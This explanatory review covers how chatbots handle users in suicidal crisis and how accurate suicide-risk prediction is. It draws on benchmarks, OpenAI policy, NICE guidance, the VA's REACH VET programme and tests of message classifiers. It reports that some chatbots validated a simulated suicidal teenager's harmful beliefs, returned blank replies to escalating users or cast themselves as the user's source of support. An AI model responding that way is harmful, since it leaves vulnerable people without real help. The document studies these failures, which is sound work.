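Here $w_i$ is the importance, from 1 to 20, that a clinician gave to criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the reply met it and 0 if not. The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for reference replies edited by the clinicians. The models almost never moralised or wrote anything harmful. They were much weaker at calming the situation, where the median model met 46% of the weighted criteria.

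The most quoted result is that, of the 36,337 conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified in 12,824 (35.3%). UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, a summary of a report in TIME, wrongly described this as a failure to direct people to help in 35% of test dialogues. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the deficient conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis.

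That figure leaves out crises the models failed to recognise. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, met only about a fifth of the recognition criteria. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic in which six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was faint or built up slowly. The test used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians.

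The two larger studies fit together better than their headlines suggest. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service, and their openers left little doubt about the subject. Rein and colleagues wanted the particular service or safety step that suited the scenario. Chatbots seem to be reliable at a generic referral after a plain disclosure and less reliable at anything finer. (Longer replies also tended to score higher in *DistressBench*, and an adjustment for length would move the top model from first place to seventh, so the ranking deserves less trust than the general pattern.)

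An automatic filter caused a worse failure in one of the models that Rein and colleagues tested. The model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those that showed a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. For an agitated person who has just asked for help, a blank reply could be worse than an unwanted phone call, even though it would look like a mild intervention because it restricts nothing and reports nobody.

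A chatbot can also give a crisis referral and harmful content in the same reply. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers posed as a suicidal teenage girl in conversations with several chatbots. Grok 4.3 gave her two crisis lines in a reply that the researchers coded as validating her harmful beliefs. A test that checked only for a phone number would have passed that reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro at one point suggested distractions and gave no crisis resource. These are single replies from one run, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

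### When the user says no

Many people in a crisis do not want to call anyone, and the chatbots differed in how they responded to this reluctance. Nepal and colleagues had the simulated user decline each referral, up to ten times, until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal at least half the time. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

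Ranking the chatbots only by how often they repeated a referral to outside help would overlook how often they asked about the user's safety. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it almost endlessly, but once the user had changed the subject to medieval history, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help asked about barriers to seeking it, although laypeople who train in suicide prevention learn to work through those barriers. The chatbots that stopped repeating the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and nobody has yet tested which approach gets more people to contact a human.

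The test used a developer interface, without the extra instructions or banners that the consumer apps may add. A banner with its own classifier could still direct users to help after the model stops mentioning it. But once Claude's banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. If Claude Opus 5.5 behaves in the app as it did in the test, a user who closes the banner and declines one referral might see no further mention of outside help until the banner can reappear.

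There are few figures on how often crisis banners appear when they should. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article on an app maker's site, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to over 50%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an equivalent figure in describing its own feature. Anthropic's published scores, such as 86% appropriate responses from Claude Opus 4.5 in longer conversations, are for Claude's replies, not the banner.

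Even a banner that always appeared might do only modest good. Nepal and colleagues note that when search engines show crisis lines to people looking up suicide, only a minority call. Crisis Text Line, an American service, has heard from people who learned of it through chatbots, but its representative Kelly Zuromski said it remains unclear how effective such recommendations are, according to UA.News. These limits are a reason for companies not to treat the banner as a sufficient response, but they don't justify having a reviewer approve it first, which would only delay it.

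### Serious steps in an emergency

The argument for letting the system call for help without a reviewer is most persuasive when a user writes that she has just taken an overdose. Her meaning is plain, and a reviewer who aims to finish within an hour may confirm the danger too late.

One answer is that the hour's delay depends on staffing. A company could put the few messages of this kind at the front of the queue and have somebody read them within minutes, as crisis lines already do around the clock. The strong version of the argument would then depend on the few minutes saved and on the hope that the automatic decision was right. The message might come from a novelist or someone testing the system, and a reviewer can often see that quickly from the rest of the chat.

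The other answer is that automatic police visits could reach far more people than those about to die. In a September 2025 interview reported by Fox News, Altman reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide kill themselves each week and about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of them had been talking to it. NPR calculated from OpenAI's data that about 1.35 million users a week write explicitly about suicidal plans or intent. Even if all of Altman's 1,500 were among them, police visits to the whole group would reach roughly 900 people for each one who died that week. An explicit report of an overdose is much stronger evidence than talk of a plan, so a narrower trigger would do better, but someone would have to establish how much better before letting software send the police.

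OpenAI has shifted its position on emergency calls but has never adopted a policy of letting the system make them without a reviewer. In August 2025, it said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". It also planned to offer one-click access to emergency services, which is nearly as fast as an automatic call but leaves the decision with the user. In September, Altman said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities about young people who talk seriously about suicide if the company could not reach their parents. His written rule for minors, published that month, limited such calls to cases of imminent harm.

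The most recent general statement is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT offers local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. The document does not mention police referrals for self-harm, so it neither renews nor withdraws the August 2025 position on adults. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced that position or the September rule for minors.

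The same document requires human review even for threats of violence, where the possible victim has agreed to nothing and time may be just as short. OpenAI's reason is that automated systems can pick up signs of danger without fully capturing intent or nuance. If a classifier can't be trusted to summon armed officers to protect a stranger, there is no obvious reason to trust it to summon them for the user's own good. A false report of violence may be worse for the user than a false report of suicidal intent, which could be an argument for less caution in the second case, but either report can bring armed officers to the user's door.

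## The case against deciding by risk score at all

The third view is that nobody can predict suicide accurately enough to use the prediction to decide what help a person receives, so it matters little whether software or a clinician acts on it. Many suicide researchers hold this view, and it is official advice in England.

NICE advises the English health service on treatment, and its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) bars staff from using "risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide or repetition of self-harm". It also bars them from using these tools to "determine who should and should not be offered treatment or who should be discharged". Two more recommendations forbid sorting people into low, medium and high risk for the same purposes. A clinician who sorts patients by judgement alone also breaks those two recommendations, so human review would not resolve NICE's objection.

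NICE recommends that a mental health professional assess everyone who has self-harmed as early as possible and focus on the person's needs. The professional asks about the person's history, current problems that could change, upcoming events and anything that protects them, and works out with them how these fit together. For a man who took an overdose after losing his job, that might lead to debt advice and treatment for his drinking, whatever a scale would have predicted. Despite the ban on forecasting, staff still have to establish whether there is immediate concern for the person's safety.

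Other guidance varies in strictness. In 2025, NHS England extended NICE's position to all mental health practitioners. NHS England called fixed risk categories "unacceptable", according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*. Mughal, Ougrin and colleagues (2025) tell doctors not to "solely" use scores or categories to inform treatment in *Assessment and management of self-harm and suicide risk in young people*. The word "solely" lets doctors count a score as one piece of evidence among several.

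Supporters of the English guidance often cite what they call the low-risk paradox. Healthcare Conferences UK's *NHS England Releases New Guidance* reports that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, that five of them are in contact with mental health services, and that staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last assessment. This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it sounds, because an informative rating could produce the same result. If clinicians rated 95% of patients as low risk, and the other 5% were five times as likely to die, about 79% of the deaths would still occur in the low-risk group because it is so large. The figures do show that a low rating is a poor reason to send someone home without help.

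### Fifty-three studies of machine learning

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether modern algorithms had made NICE's advice obsolete. They pooled 53 studies, 44 of them published since 2020, covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. They counted only deaths and self-harm treated in hospital, and excluded studies that relied on self-reports. Where a study gave results at several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores.

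Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. The positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who went on to have the outcome, was 6% for suicide, 9% for suicide and self-harm combined, and 16% to 17% for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms predict no better than the old paper scales and are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets treatment.

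The 82% figure is less reliable than the 45%. It comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select a group of people who have harmed themselves and a comparison group who have not. Cohort studies, which follow a whole population of patients and count what happens, found a sensitivity of 46% for the same outcome. This means the algorithms gave a lower-risk rating to more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died.

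In a case-control study, researchers choose the proportion of cases, often half the sample, and this inflates the PPV. The design can also make the model's task easier. In one of the pooled studies, Cansel and colleagues compared people who had come to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. Of the 218 people in the sample, 45% were cases, and the PPV was 83.5%. In a population where 2% of people had the outcome, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 11%. Even that estimate is probably too high, since doctors rarely need help telling a patient who has just attempted suicide from a healthy person and instead need to know which of many distressed patients will attempt it next.

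Spittal and colleagues corrected for the first problem by applying the base rates from cohort studies to both designs. The positive predictive values for self-harm were then almost the same, at 16% and 17%.

The research is also poor. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. Poor studies usually overstate a model's accuracy, so the true accuracy may be even lower. A well-run study could in principle find higher accuracy than the pooled estimate.

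### From 0.1% to 66% with the same model

The pooled likelihood ratios, the factors by which a flag multiplies the odds, ran from 6.5 to 9.9. To show how much the base rate matters, Spittal and colleagues worked out the PPV that a model with a given ratio would achieve over one year in different populations:

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV at ratio 10 | PPV at ratio 20 | PPV at ratio 50 |
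|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

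With a ratio of 10, slightly better than any the reviewers found, a flag is almost worthless in the first row and right two times in three in the last, which concerns repeated self-harm. For suicide itself, the highest PPV at that ratio is about 17%.

Using these models only on a hospital's highest-risk patients would still produce many false positives, because clinicians want to know about the next days or weeks, when far fewer outcomes occur than in a year. After leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of people self-harm within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. Over those four weeks, even if a model had a positive likelihood ratio of 20, only 30% of the patients it flagged would self-harm.

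Models also seem to be worse at telling such patients apart, probably because nearly all of them have the risk factors that the models use. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* reports how often record-based models gave a person who died by suicide a higher score than a person who did not, using three comparison groups. A coin toss would get 50%. Among patients with a past psychiatric hospitalisation, the results were 61%, 74% and 51%, all significantly lower than for patients in general. So the table's bottom rows, which assume that the ratio stays the same as the base rate rises, may be too optimistic.

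### What a clinician's signature adds

Requiring a clinician to confirm a score improves the forecast only if the clinician knows something that the score leaves out. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 ways of predicting suicide, ten of which relied on clinical judgement. The odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high in the higher-risk group as in the lower-risk group when clinicians chose the groups, and 11.6 times as high when machine learning did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the machine-learning figure may be inflated because the analysis left out studies that tested a finished model on new data. Still, these results give no sign that clinicians forecast suicide better than software.

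Clinicians' detailed notes help only a little in predicting suicide. In *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, patients whose evaluations recorded suicidal thoughts were about 1.6 times as likely as others to die by suicide within a year.

Suppose a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 flags a patient who has just left a psychiatric hospital. The flag raises the patient's estimated risk of suicide within a year from 0.5% to 4.8%. If a clinician's independent opinion then tripled the odds, the estimate would reach about 13%. That estimate is useful, but about seven in eight such patients would not die by suicide that year. If the clinician instead read the same record and merely agreed with the score, the risk would stay at 4.8%, though the clinician's signature might make it look higher.

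Supporters of human confirmation can reply that the clinician should talk to the patient, find out what is wrong and offer something for it, rather than forecast the risk again. NICE would agree, but then the care depends on the conversation, and the score is used only to choose who gets one. The largest programme of this kind, run for American veterans, uses a score this way.

### REACH VET, from score to phone call

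The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run REACH VET across its health system since early 2017. Once a month, a statistical model uses electronic records to estimate the suicide risk of every patient who has used VA care in the past two years. The original model used 61 variables, which researchers had narrowed down from 381, including recent suicide attempts, prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses such as depression. The programme flags the top 0.1% of scores at each facility, about 6,300 patients a month nationally. Because this share is fixed, the number of flags stays the same when the overall level of risk rises or falls.

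A coordinator at each facility sees the names of flagged veterans on a dashboard and contacts the right clinician. The clinician reviews the veteran's treatment, considers what to add, gets in touch and records what was done. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, describes the usual call in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, asks what would help and offers resources, which the veteran can decline.

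Staff took a while to do all this reliably. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that clinicians tried to reach 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. McCarthy reported in a set of slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, that the figure was 99% by September 2021 and that 89% of the attempts succeeded. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams still made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

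### How accurate the flags were

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recomputed the scores of about 6.3 million patients for five months of 2018 and checked what happened in the 30 days after each scoring. These are the monthly averages:

| | Suicide | Suicide attempt or suicide |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with the outcome | 179 | 2,236 |
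| Flagged patients with the outcome | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of outcomes outside the flagged group | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Flagged veterans were 19 times as likely as unflagged veterans to die by suicide that month, but only about one flagged veteran in 1,850 did. Nearly all the deaths were among the millions of veterans the programme did not flag.

The 0.054% needs context before anyone uses it against the model. Harris and colleagues point out that with 179 deaths and about 6,300 flags, even a perfect model could not have had a PPV above 2.8%. The figure also covers only 30 days. When McCarthy and colleagues followed a cohort for six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients died by suicide, or 0.28%, about five times the 30-day figure. The programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some deaths that would have counted as correct predictions, though Harris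 and colleagues think this effect was minimal.

None of these points explains away the 98.1%. A programme that reaches one patient in a thousand will miss most deaths unless risk is extremely concentrated, and in these records it is not. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped to refine the model, says the flagged group accounts for 2% to 3% of VA suicides. He told Government Executive that, for the same money, another model applied only to veterans who had recently been in hospital would find three times as many of those who die by suicide.

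The model did much better on attempts, although nobody had trained it to predict them. A flagged veteran was about 170 times as likely as an unflagged one to attempt or die by suicide within the month. Much of the gap is probably because the model's inputs include earlier attempts, and people who have made one often make another.

The VA's REACH VET model flagged a much higher share of veterans with recent involvement in the criminal justice system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. But only 0.1% of those flagged in this group died by suicide. When researchers retrained the model on these veterans alone, it correctly predicted more suicide attempts but no more deaths (*Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*).

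### Fewer attempts, but no detectable change in deaths

A programme with poor predictions can still help the people it reaches. McCarthy and colleagues looked for such a benefit in the records of 173,313 veterans. They could not simply compare patients before and after they were flagged, because the model flags people when they are doing worst, and many would have improved anyway.

They therefore used a "triple difference". The share of flagged patients with a recorded attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after. Among patients who had just missed the cut-off, it fell by 4 points, a gap of 6 points. The researchers then made the same comparison for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, using the scores patients would have had. The falls were 7 and 3 points, a gap of 4 points. The difference between the two gaps is a 2-point reduction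 that might be due to REACH VET.

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, the figure most people quote. The groups differed little in age or sex, so it is surprising that the adjustment more than doubled the estimate, and the smaller, unadjusted figure seems safer to rely on. Flagged patients also had slightly more completed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans. The VA did not randomise patients, and some differences in earlier trends remained after the triple comparison, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

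Deaths did not fall detectably. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, compared the same kinds of groups over a longer follow-up of two years. After 24 months, the programme was associated with a suicide rate 0.92 times what it would otherwise have been. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, which is consistent with anything from a cut of about a third in suicides among flagged patients to a rise of almost a quarter. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, and they had fewer than 270,000 observations. Their result is therefore not evidence that the programme fails to save lives, but it does mean that nobody can defend REACH VET by pointing to lives saved.

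The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, so the accuracy figures above describe the old version. The new version uses 650 predictors and identifies cases better, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, but that summary doesn't give its sensitivity or PPV. If the VA keeps flagging one patient in a thousand each month and the suicide rate stays about the same, the 2.8% ceiling will also apply to the new model.

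### When a weak forecast is worth acting on

Seena Fazel, an Oxford psychiatrist who develops suicide prediction models, thinks critics have drawn the wrong lesson from figures like these. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that a model's usefulness can't be judged from a low positive predictive value (PPV) until someone specifies what will follow from a flag. A low PPV may not matter if a flag does no harm and the response brings other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths.

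A small inequality captures the argument. Let $B$ be the average benefit of the response to a person who is truly at risk, and $H$ the harm and cost of giving it to a person who is not. Acting on a flag does more good than harm if

$$\text{PPV} > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If a needless phone call does a thousandth as much harm as a needed one does good, a PPV of just over 0.1% is enough. If a needless involuntary examination does a fifth as much harm as a needed one does good, the PPV has to exceed 17%, which is about the highest the pooled models reached for suicide in any of the populations above. (Both ratios are invented.) If the response helps nobody, $B$ is zero and no forecast is accurate enough to justify it.

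Ross and colleagues estimated how accurate suicide-risk prediction must be for intervention to be cost-effective in American primary care, in an economic model that Seyedsalehi and Fazel summarise. They assumed a specificity of 95%. For a safety plan followed by telephone calls to be cost-effective, the positive predictive value had to reach 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. These thresholds are very low. At 0.07%, more than 1,400 people would receive the plan and the calls for each one who would otherwise die.

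REACH VET's figure of 5.2% for attempts or deaths within a month is far above the thresholds for attempts. For deaths, its one-month figure of 0.054% is just below the lower threshold, and its six-month figure of 0.28% is above both. The comparison is loose because the VA flags a much smaller share of a different population, but it suggests that a clinician's phone call may well be worth making on evidence this weak.

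Spittal and colleagues anticipated the economic argument. They cite the same kind of simulation, in which a contact and follow-up programme became cost-effective once sensitivity reached 17%, and therapy once it reached 36%. They answer that a model with such low sensitivity misses more people than it finds, and that many of the people it misses would have benefited from the help. That is true, but the pooled sensitivity in their own cohort studies, about 45% at similar specificity, is above both thresholds. People below the cut-off are worse off only if the hospital cuts their existing care to pay for the programme, or if staff read the absence of a flag as reassurance.

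NICE's committee worried about this. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) re-examined the evidence behind the ban and found that the committee's review included only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm, and neither tested what happens to patients when a service adopts a tool. The committee relied mainly on its own experience. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that a service might use scores to deny care, but note that nobody has shown this happens more often with a tool than without one. They also object that NHS England extended the rule to other patients without a new review.

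Their criticism of the process is fair, but *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* has since supplied much of the missing evidence on prediction. NICE's claim that tools predict poorly is now much better supported than it was in 2022, although the claim that they do more harm than good is not.

Researchers on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Fazel declares that he helped to build some of the models he defends. Greg Carter, last author on the 2025 review, is also first author of the 2016 Australian and New Zealand guideline, which took the same position as NICE.

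Fazel also wants models to report probabilities instead of categories. His group's OxSATS calculator uses 11 facts about a person who has self-harmed to estimate their risk of suicide within 12 months, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the group tested it on other patients. A doctor and patient can use a probability to choose a threshold that suits the decision, perhaps a higher one for admission if the patient has plenty of support at home. This would be better than a bare label of "high risk", but a 2% risk would still not be a reason to detain someone.

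The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. NICE is mainly concerned about scores being used to take care away, while Fazel mostly defends using them to add care. Fazel and his co-author agree that services should test a model's effect on patients before adopting it, ideally with random assignment. In 2024 they knew of no study that had done this in the way they wanted. A randomised trial now under way in three American health systems will measure suicide attempts.

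Neither side's argument supports using a score to impose an intervention on a patient. The economic case depends on a response that is cheap and welcome, so it doesn't justify police visits or involuntary examinations, which are expensive and unwelcome.

### Accuracy by race

A pooled figure can hide a model that works for most patients but fails a minority. In the most worrying example in the 2025 review, Haroz and colleagues tested record-based models on 16,835 patients of an American Indian health service. The result that Spittal and colleagues extracted had a sensitivity of 36.7% and a specificity of 71.9%. The model flagged about 28% of all patients and 37% of those who harmed themselves within 90 days. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have included about 28% of those who harmed themselves. A flag raised the estimated risk from 1.9% to 2.5%, a likelihood ratio of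 1.3, compared with 9.4 in the pooled cohort studies of self-harm.

We can't tell from one service how much of this is due to race. Its patients may get some of their care elsewhere, its staff may record diagnoses differently, and its threshold flagged far more people than most. Whatever the reason, the pooled average would have misled a hospital that adopted the model based on it about these patients. Spittal and colleagues could not assess bias in the individual algorithms they pooled.

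The evidence on veterans is more reassuring but less detailed. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* (2024) found good calibration across subgroups that included race, so a stated risk of 1% meant roughly the same thing for Black and white veterans. A single cut-off could still find a smaller share of future suicides in one group than in another. If the people who die in one group tend to have short medical records, their scores may be accurate on average but too low to be flagged. Oak Ridge promises "equitable performance across demographic groups" for REACH VET 2.0, but its summary gives no figures by group.

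The original REACH VET model used race as a predictor. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported in 2024 that the model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women. It gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women, and it did not include military sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans report to their VA clinician. Version 2.0 includes sexual trauma and partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), an article on Military.com.

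With race removed from the model, two veterans with otherwise identical records now get the same score, but the scores may not be equally accurate. If white veterans die by suicide more often than Black veterans with the same history, a model that ignores race will tend to underestimate white veterans' risk and overestimate Black veterans' risk. If the apparent difference came from gaps in the old data, removing race may correct an error. The VA can tell which is true only by checking calibration and sensitivity separately for each group, and for small groups it may need years of data. Only 0.6% of the observations in the mortality study by Dent and colleagues came from American Indian or Alaska Native veterans.

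### From health records to chat logs

The base-rate problem applies fully to chat platforms because it does not depend on the source of the data. A chatbot's users resemble the general population more than they resemble psychiatric hospital patients. At a base rate of 0.01% a year, a model would need a likelihood ratio above 1,000 to reach a PPV of 10%. No pooled result for health records came close to that, so a company that claimed to know which of its users would die by suicide would need very strong evidence.

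The accuracy figures apply much less well to chatbots. A health record contains earlier attempts and hospital stays, which most chatbot companies never see, but it can be months out of date, while a chat log shows what someone is thinking now. Most message classifiers also judge expressed risk rather than future behaviour, so a PPV of 0.054% for death within a month doesn't measure how often they are right.

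Health-service data give some idea of how well expressed suicidal thoughts predict death. A common depression questionnaire asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that outpatients who answer "nearly every day" are six times as likely to die by suicide in the next 90 days as those who choose the lowest answer. But McCarthy reports that, among VA patients who had answered that question, 72% of those who died by suicide had screened negative. People may be franker with a chatbot than on a clinic's form, as Sophie Rottenberg was. If so, a chat classifier could miss fewer of the people who go on to die by suicide, but nobody seems to have tested this by linking chat logs to death records.

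REACH VET's benefits would be the hardest part to reproduce. The veterans who received a call already had clinicians, who could open their records, change a prescription or book an appointment. The programme also had a coordinator at every facility to make sure that somebody called. A chatbot company that alerts a user's mother has no such clinicians or coordinators. The fall in attempts among veterans is therefore weak evidence for such alerts, even if the company's classifier were more accurate than the VA's.

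Companies can't fully adopt NICE's alternative either. No company could have a mental health professional assess hundreds of millions of users, and most users don't need it. But companies can adopt the principle that help should depend on what a person needs and not on a forecast. A low score would then be no reason to withhold support from a user who writes that she can't stop thinking about dying.

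## How accurately classifiers judge what people write

Most chat classifiers grade only what a person has expressed, so the poor record of suicide prediction does not settle how well they work. Tests by companies and researchers since late 2025 show that classifiers can usually tell a plainly alarming message from an ordinary one. They are much worse at the finer distinctions that might determine whether a user sees a helpline banner or gets a visit from the police.

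### What a label on a message measures

Accuracy figures for message classifiers measure how often a classifier agrees with labels that people assigned by reading the text. A psychiatrist who labels a post as severe has not interviewed the writer or seen their history, and will probably never learn what the writer did next. A classifier that always agreed with the psychiatrist would repeat the psychiatrist's mistakes, so it could still be a poor guide to who is in danger.

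Readers also disagree, and how much depends on the material. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians sorted 1,800 messages into crisis and non-crisis and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But language models had written those messages. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages were about things like appointments and insurance. When two clinicians checked 794 human-written messages from a public dataset, they changed 55 (7%) of the existing labels.

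Conversations are harder to judge. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues had five psychologists read 662 simulated chats between a chatbot and an AI model playing a patient. The psychologists' agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations but only 0.60 for single turns, on a scale similar to kappa. They usually picked the same turn as the start of the danger, and when they disagreed, their choices were about two turns apart. The researchers, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, counted a turn as risky if any one psychologist had flagged it. Under a stricter rule, some of their classifier's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

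Training and a detailed form may help readers agree, judging by studies in which clinicians rated chatbots' replies instead of users' risk. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained six clinicians to use a 30-item form, and their agreement reached 0.77. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the ratings that two clinicians gave the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41. (The two statistics are not directly comparable.)

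Labels can also differ in whether they identify harmful text or people at risk. A graphic news report may be harmful content even though its author is safe, while "I'm so tired of being here" would not harm readers but may come from someone in danger. Companies built moderation tools to find harmful content, so a developer who uses one to find people at risk is using it for a different purpose.

### Grading 516 posts by severity

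Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well such tools do that job. Over one week in May 2026 they collected 516 posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, gave each post one of four severity levels based on the Columbia scale:

| Level | What the post contains | Usual clinical response | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Make resources available | 127 |
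| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Safety planning and follow-up | 54 |
| Behaviour | Thoughts of a method, access to means, or urgency | Prompt evaluation | 123 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye, or an immediate plan | Emergency care | 212 |

Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 of the posts, and no two readers differed by more than one level. Only Kim labelled the other 496.

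The researchers compared OpenAI's moderation tool with language models given Kim's definitions in their instructions. OpenAI's tool returns scores for self-harm content but no severity level, so the researchers combined its scores and divided them into four bands by eye.

They reported several measures. The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity, and is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

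One F1 score shows how well a method separated the top two levels from the bottom two. Macro F1 is the average of separate F1 scores for the four levels, so a method that never recognises the rarest level loses as much as one that never recognises the commonest. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises an error by the square of its distance, so that confusing Indicator with Attempt counts nine times as much as being one level out:

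$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of posts that the method put at level $i$ and Kim put at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance.

| Method | F1, top two levels against bottom two | Macro F1 | Weighted kappa | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 85.5% |
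| Simple word-frequency model | 0.858 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.773 | 0.520 | 0.656 | 88.0% |
| Majority vote of three models | 0.802 | 0.542 | 0.657 | 88.4% |

OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.860, but a program that called every post severe would have scored 0.787, because 335 of the 516 posts were in the top two levels. The word-frequency model also did practically as well as OpenAI's tool. Still, a company could reasonably use a split like this to decide which conversations a reviewer reads first.

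A company could not use the tool to choose between responses. The tool put 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the Attempt level. Its F1 was 0.712 for Attempt and 0.175 for Ideation. If a company sent police to everyone at this top level, many of those people would have expressed only a wish not to exist.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, and the gap in macro F1 is too large to be chance: the 95% intervals are 0.519 to 0.599 for Haiku and 0.354 to 0.439 for the tool. Even so, Haiku put four posts in ten at the wrong level. The prompted models could also err in the more dangerous direction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt, recognised only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts. (Some of the others may not have been emergencies, since the level includes past attempts.)

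Claude Fable 5 cost about seven times as much per post as Haiku and scored lower. Asking Haiku to reason step by step before answering lowered its macro F1 to 0.435, although the same instruction raised its accuracy from 72% to 77% on a second set of short sentences. Showing Haiku 32 labelled examples improved its ordering of severity, raising weighted kappa from 0.698 to 0.769 on the posts not used as examples.

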